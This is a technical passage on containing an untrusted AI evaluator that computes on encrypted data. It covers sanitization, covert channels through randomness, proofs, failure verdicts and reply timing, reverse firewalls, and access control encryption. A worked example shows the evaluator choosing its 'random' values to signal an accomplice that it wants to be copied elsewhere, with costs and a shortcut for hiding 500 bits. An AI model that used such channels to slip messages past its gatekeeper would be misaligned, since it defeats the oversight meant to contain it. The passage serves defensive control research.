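Sanitization is still useful after a proof of exact evaluation, even though the proof should leave the evaluator no choice of c. Proof software can contain mistakes, and the agreed function may let the evaluator add secret inputs. The noise in an honest ciphertext can also depend on values inside the computation. Hal can't see the noise, but it might be able to influence it slightly through what it computes, and a reader with the key could then look for a pattern.

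This order doesn't work with *Laminate* and other schemes that compute the proof under encryption. Only the key holder can check such a proof, so the gatekeeper has to pass it on encrypted. The gatekeeper can sanitize each ciphertext in the proof, but sanitizing preserves the messages inside, including any that the evaluator chose as a signal.

### Messages in the proof

The proof has far more room for hidden data than the ciphertext. Northstar's proof of one TFHE refresh is 0.84 megabytes (6.7 million bits), about 1,500 times the size of an FHEW ciphertext that encrypts one bit. Soundness rules out proofs of false statements, but a true statement can have an enormous number of valid proofs. Many proof systems use random numbers to hide the prover's secrets, and the verifier can't tell whether the prover chose them at random.

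Biryukov, Feher and Vitto (2019) found efficient 70-bit hidden channels in the proof system and commitments of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the details of a payment. A maliciously modified prover could use these channels to tag a user's private transactions, letting an attacker who checks the transactions link them. The transactions would look ordinary to everyone else. The prover probably needs a shortcut, since finding 70 chosen bits by trial and error would take about 2⁷⁰ attempts.

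Deleting the proof closes this channel, but the key holder then has to trust that the gatekeeper checked it. The gatekeeper could instead attach its own zero-knowledge proof that it had a valid proof for some c and that c′ came from sanitizing c, which would reveal nothing about the old proof. This would be slow, because at Northstar's speed, proving sixteen washes would take about two minutes per ciphertext, and the gatekeeper would also have to prove that it had checked the evaluator's proof.

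### Who draws the random numbers?

Exact evaluation needs a deterministic algorithm, but Döttling and Dujmovic note that circuit-private evaluation must be randomized. An evaluator that sanitizes its own output and proves that it did so would therefore have to choose random numbers, and it could pick ones that encode a message.

In the toy scheme with q = 64 and s = (1, 1), suppose the evaluator has reached the last step of sanitization with the ciphertext ((18, 60), 15), which encrypts 0. The public key contains these encryptions of zero:

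- r₁ = ((7, 20), 28)
- r₂ = ((30, 11), 40)
- r₃ = ((9, 33), 42)

The evaluator should add or subtract a random selection of them and then add a small random number f to b. Instead, it has agreed with an accomplice that "odd, odd, even" means the AI wants to be copied to another machine. It keeps trying until the three numbers fit:

| Attempt | Random choice | Result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add r₁, f = 2 | ((25, 16), 45) | odd, even, odd |
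| 2 | subtract r₂, f = −3 | ((52, 49), 36) | even, odd, even |
| 3 | add r₁ and r₂, f = 1 | ((55, 27), 20) | odd, odd, even |

All three results decrypt to 0 and come from random choices that the algorithm allows. The evaluator sends the third and can truthfully prove that it followed the sanitization algorithm with some set of random numbers.

There are eight patterns, so the evaluator needs about eight attempts on average. For k chosen bits it needs about 2ᵏ. It doesn't have to repeat all sixteen washes each time, because changing the last random addition is enough. For FHEW this means adding one more list of 501 numbers. If a computer can make a million attempts per second, the times are:

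| Hidden bits in one ciphertext | Average attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |

The evaluator can hide more data by putting a few bits in each of many ciphertexts. With a 1,000-bit answer, it can hide 20 bits in each of 1,000 ciphertexts, or 20,000 bits in total, in about 17 minutes.

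When q is even, as in FHEW, the evaluator can also avoid the search. Both entries of r₃ are odd, so adding it flips both entries of a from even to odd. The evaluator can then choose f = 1 to make b even, which gives ((27, 29), 58) and matches the right pattern. For a real FHEW ciphertext, the evaluator can solve 500 linear equations modulo 2 to find which encryptions of zero to add. This takes well under a second and lets it set the lowest bit of every entry of a, so it can hide 500 bits. The shortcut fails when q is odd, because wrapping around then switches numbers between odd and even, but trial and error still works.

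So the random numbers must come from someone other than the evaluator. The simplest arrangement is for the gatekeeper to draw them and do the sanitizing itself, as in step 3 above.

The gatekeeper could also leave sanitization to the evaluator and supply only a short random seed. The evaluator first commits to c, then receives the seed, expands it into all the numbers that sanitization needs, and proves that it used them. If it knew the seed before committing, it could search for a version of c that gives a useful result. The gatekeeper must treat a refusal to finish as a failed job, or the evaluator could keep quitting until it gets a seed it likes. The seed must also stay hidden from outside readers, who could otherwise use it to work back towards c. This saves the gatekeeper little time, since checking sixteen proofs at Northstar's speed takes about half a second, compared with about 1.1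 seconds for sixteen refreshes.

*Steganography Free Zero Knowledge* (2023) deals with the same conflict in proof systems. Most cryptography needs randomness, so it can't be removed altogether. The paper's protocols instead have a preparation phase, in which hidden communication is still possible, followed by an execution phase, in which it isn't. If the preparation happens before malware infects the computer, the malware can't leak anything later without being detected. A key holder could similarly draw the seed for sanitization before an untrusted evaluator gets access to the machine, provided a proof of exact evaluation fixes c.

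### Verdicts and timing

The evaluator can always make its proof fail. If the gatekeeper then sends nothing, or asks for another attempt, anyone watching the connection learns one bit. An evaluator that runs one job a day could send 365 bits a year this way. If the gatekeeper allows up to 1,000 attempts at a single job, the evaluator can send about 10 bits by choosing which attempt succeeds.

Here the evaluator uses the gatekeeper's reaction only to signal to someone else. It learns nothing about the key, unlike in the key-recovery attacks described earlier.

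To prevent this, the gatekeeper can use the silent abort described earlier. If the proof fails, the gatekeeper encrypts a default answer, sanitizes the ciphertext and sends it as usual. A second encrypted bit can show the key holder whether the job failed, but the key holder should keep that information private.

The evaluator can also send a message through the timing of its reply. If it can answer at any second within an hour, it has 3,600 choices, which can carry about 12 bits, or about 22 bits if the accomplice can measure milliseconds. Adding a fixed delay to each reply wouldn't help, because the differences in timing would remain. The gatekeeper should release the result at a fixed time after sending out the job and count a late reply as a failure. That interval must be long enough for the slowest honest run and the gatekeeper's own work.

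### The permitted message

With a sound proof and no secret inputs, the evaluator can't change the decrypted answer. Hal can still choose the answer, within whatever limits the arbiter enforces. A 1,000-bit answer lets Hal send up to 1,000 bits, and the gatekeeper can't tell an ordinary report from one whose wording contains a second message.

Cryptography can't remove this channel without also removing the answer. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* gives the example of a commitment scheme, in which a sender locks in a message and reveals it later. The paper notes that no intermediary can stop the sender from passing information to the receiver without breaking the protocol, because the protocol exists to deliver the sender's message.

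The experimenter can only shrink the permitted message, for example by setting problems with few acceptable answers. If eight answers would satisfy the arbiter, Hal can convey three bits by choosing among them.

### Reverse firewalls

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz published their work in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about tampered hardware and a weakened cryptographic standard. They asked how someone, say Alice, can communicate securely when her own computer may be working against her. Their answer is a reverse firewall, a machine between Alice's computer and the outside world that can modify the messages going in both directions. It has three requirements:

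- It maintains functionality. If Alice's computer is honest, the protocol still works, even with several firewalls in a row.
- It preserves security. The protocol's usual guarantees hold however Alice's computer behaves.
- It resists exfiltration. Alice's computer can't leak information through it.

The third requirement, exfiltration resistance, is defined by a game. An attacker writes a tampered program for Alice's computer, and a coin toss decides whether this program or the honest one runs behind the firewall. The attacker sees the messages that come out and guesses which program is running. The firewall resists exfiltration if no efficient attacker can guess noticeably better than chance. An attacker who can't tell whether the tampered program is running can't use it to read Alice's secrets.

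The strong version of this requirement must hold for any tampered program, while the weak version must hold only for tampered programs that still do their job correctly, except with negligible probability. If we treat the evaluator as Alice's computer, the four-step gatekeeper with fixed timing and a default answer should meet the strong version against an observer without the key. It can meet only the weak version against someone who sees decrypted results, because a tampered evaluator can be programmed to fail.

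A program that almost always behaves correctly can still leak data in response to a secret command. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz describe a tampered computer that leaks Alice's data only when it receives one particular message, which an honest partner would almost never send. They propose randomizing incoming messages too. A gatekeeper can do this by adding encryptions of zero to the input ciphertexts before the evaluator sees them, so that an outsider who supplied a ciphertext can't use its digits as a command. The evaluator's proof must then refer to the randomized inputs.

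A reverse firewall requires little trust. It holds no secrets and has access only to messages and public information. When Alice's computer follows the protocol, the protocol must be secure even without the firewall. Alice's employer could install three firewalls, one of its own, one from a contractor and one from an equipment supplier, and only one would need to work correctly.

Gatekeepers for FHE can also be chained, since sanitization needs only the public key. One honest gatekeeper at the end of the chain is enough to erase hidden messages from the ciphertext, but it can't catch a wrong answer if an earlier gatekeeper has deleted the proof. To catch wrong answers, an honest gatekeeper has to receive the original ciphertext and proof.

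### Proofs that a firewall can randomize

Sometimes a firewall can randomize a proof instead of deleting it. Suppose a prover must show that it knows the exponent w = 3 in 2ʷ = 8 modulo 23 without revealing w. Exponents can be reduced modulo 11 here, because 2¹¹ is 1 modulo 23.

1. The prover picks r = 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16. A dishonest prover could choose r to encode a message.
2. The firewall picks a random number, 5, and multiplies by 2⁵. It passes on 16 × 32 = 512, which is 6 modulo 23.
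3. The verifier sends a random challenge, 2, and the firewall passes it on unchanged.
4. The prover replies with r + 2w = 10. The firewall adds its 5 and passes on 15, which is 4 modulo 11.
5. The verifier checks that 2⁴ equals 6 × 8² modulo 23. Both are 16, so it accepts.

The verifier sees a random first message regardless of r, and only one reply then passes the check. The prover can still signal by choosing to fail, but it can't encode anything else.

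Chaya Ganesh, Bernardo Magri and Daniele Venturi extended reverse firewalls to interactive proof systems. Chakraborty, Ganesh and Sarkar explain in *Reverse Firewalls for Oblivious Transfer Extension and Applications to Zero-Knowledge* that these firewalls depend on malleability, which lets the firewall alter messages predictably without invalidating the proof. Malleability requires algebraic structure, which usually means slow public-key operations.

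A gatekeeper can't treat most succinct proofs for FHE this way. In the example, if the prover obtained its challenge by hashing its first message, the firewall's change to that message would also change the challenge, and the firewall couldn't compute the matching reply without knowing w. Proofs like Northstar's also use hash functions for their commitments, and a firewall can't adjust a hash to match altered data.

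Chakraborty and colleagues found a way to use mostly fast operations, such as hashing. Their firewall randomizes a small amount of data from which the two parties generate related random strings, and the proof uses those strings. The number of public-key operations doesn't grow with the computation. The proof is longer, however, at about 16 megabytes for a million inputs and multiplications in total and a security level of 128, compared with about 125 kilobytes for the original protocol without firewalls. It is also interactive and convinces only one verifier, so it isn't a direct replacement for a succinct proof. *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applies reverse firewalls to secure messaging.

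### Access control encryption

Ordinary encryption controls who can read a message but not who can write to whom. As *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* (2023) recounts, Ivan Damgård, Helene Haagh and Claudio Orlandi formalized access control encryption (ACE) to do both. A policy lists which senders may write to which readers. For example, a researcher with top-secret clearance may write to colleagues at the same level but not to an intern with no clearance. ACE has two main security rules:

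- Under the no-read rule, readers without permission learn nothing about a message, even if they cooperate with the sanitizer.
- Under the no-write rule, corrupt senders can't pass any information to corrupt readers if the policy forbids every sender in the group from writing to every reader in it.

The no-write rule cannot be enforced if the researcher can publish the secret directly. ACE therefore requires all outgoing messages to pass through a sanitizer, which randomly transforms each one and broadcasts the result. If the policy forbids the communication, the reader sees what looks like a random ciphertext.

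One construction gives permitted senders and the sanitizer a secret number, say 7. To send the message 20, a sender encrypts the pair (7, 20). The sanitizer picks a random s and computes under encryption

20 + s · (7 − 7) = 20 (mod 101).

It also rerandomizes the ciphertext. A sender without permission doesn't know the secret number. If it guesses 9, the result is 20 + 2s, so the reader decrypts a random number, as in the earlier example of conditional disclosure. In a real scheme, the secret is too large to guess in practice. The scheme repeats this construction for each role, so ciphertexts grow in proportion to the number of roles. A more compact construction needs indistinguishability obfuscation, and its sanitizer replaces the sender's proof with a proof that the sanitizer received a valid one.

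These examples use older encryption schemes without noise. Building an efficient version from LWE was an open problem when ACE was introduced, because a malicious sender can add just enough noise that any change by the sanitizer makes decryption fail, and the reader could learn something from the failure. Refresh can solve this, as it does in FHE sanitization, but it makes the sanitizer much slower.

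The sanitizer doesn't need to know the policy, the sender's identity or the message. It learns only each message's sending time and length. But unlike a reverse firewall, the sanitizer in this construction holds a secret, which it must not give to a corrupt sender. It must also follow its instructions and not cooperate with the people it is supposed to keep apart. Using several sanitizers in a chain can reduce the trust placed in any one of them.

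In a cryptographic box, the evaluator is the sender, the key holder is a permitted reader, and the accomplice is a forbidden one. ACE can keep the evaluator from reaching the accomplice, but it does not limit what the evaluator writes to the key holder. The no-write rule also does not protect against an accomplice who works with the key holder, because the policy allows the evaluator to write to the key holder. The gatekeeper would therefore still need a proof that the answer is correct.

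A gatekeeper that serves one evaluator and one key holder has little use for ACE, since it already knows who they are. A hospital with many departments might want ACE if an outside company runs the gatekeeper. With ACE, the company could enforce the hospital's rules without learning which departments exchange results.
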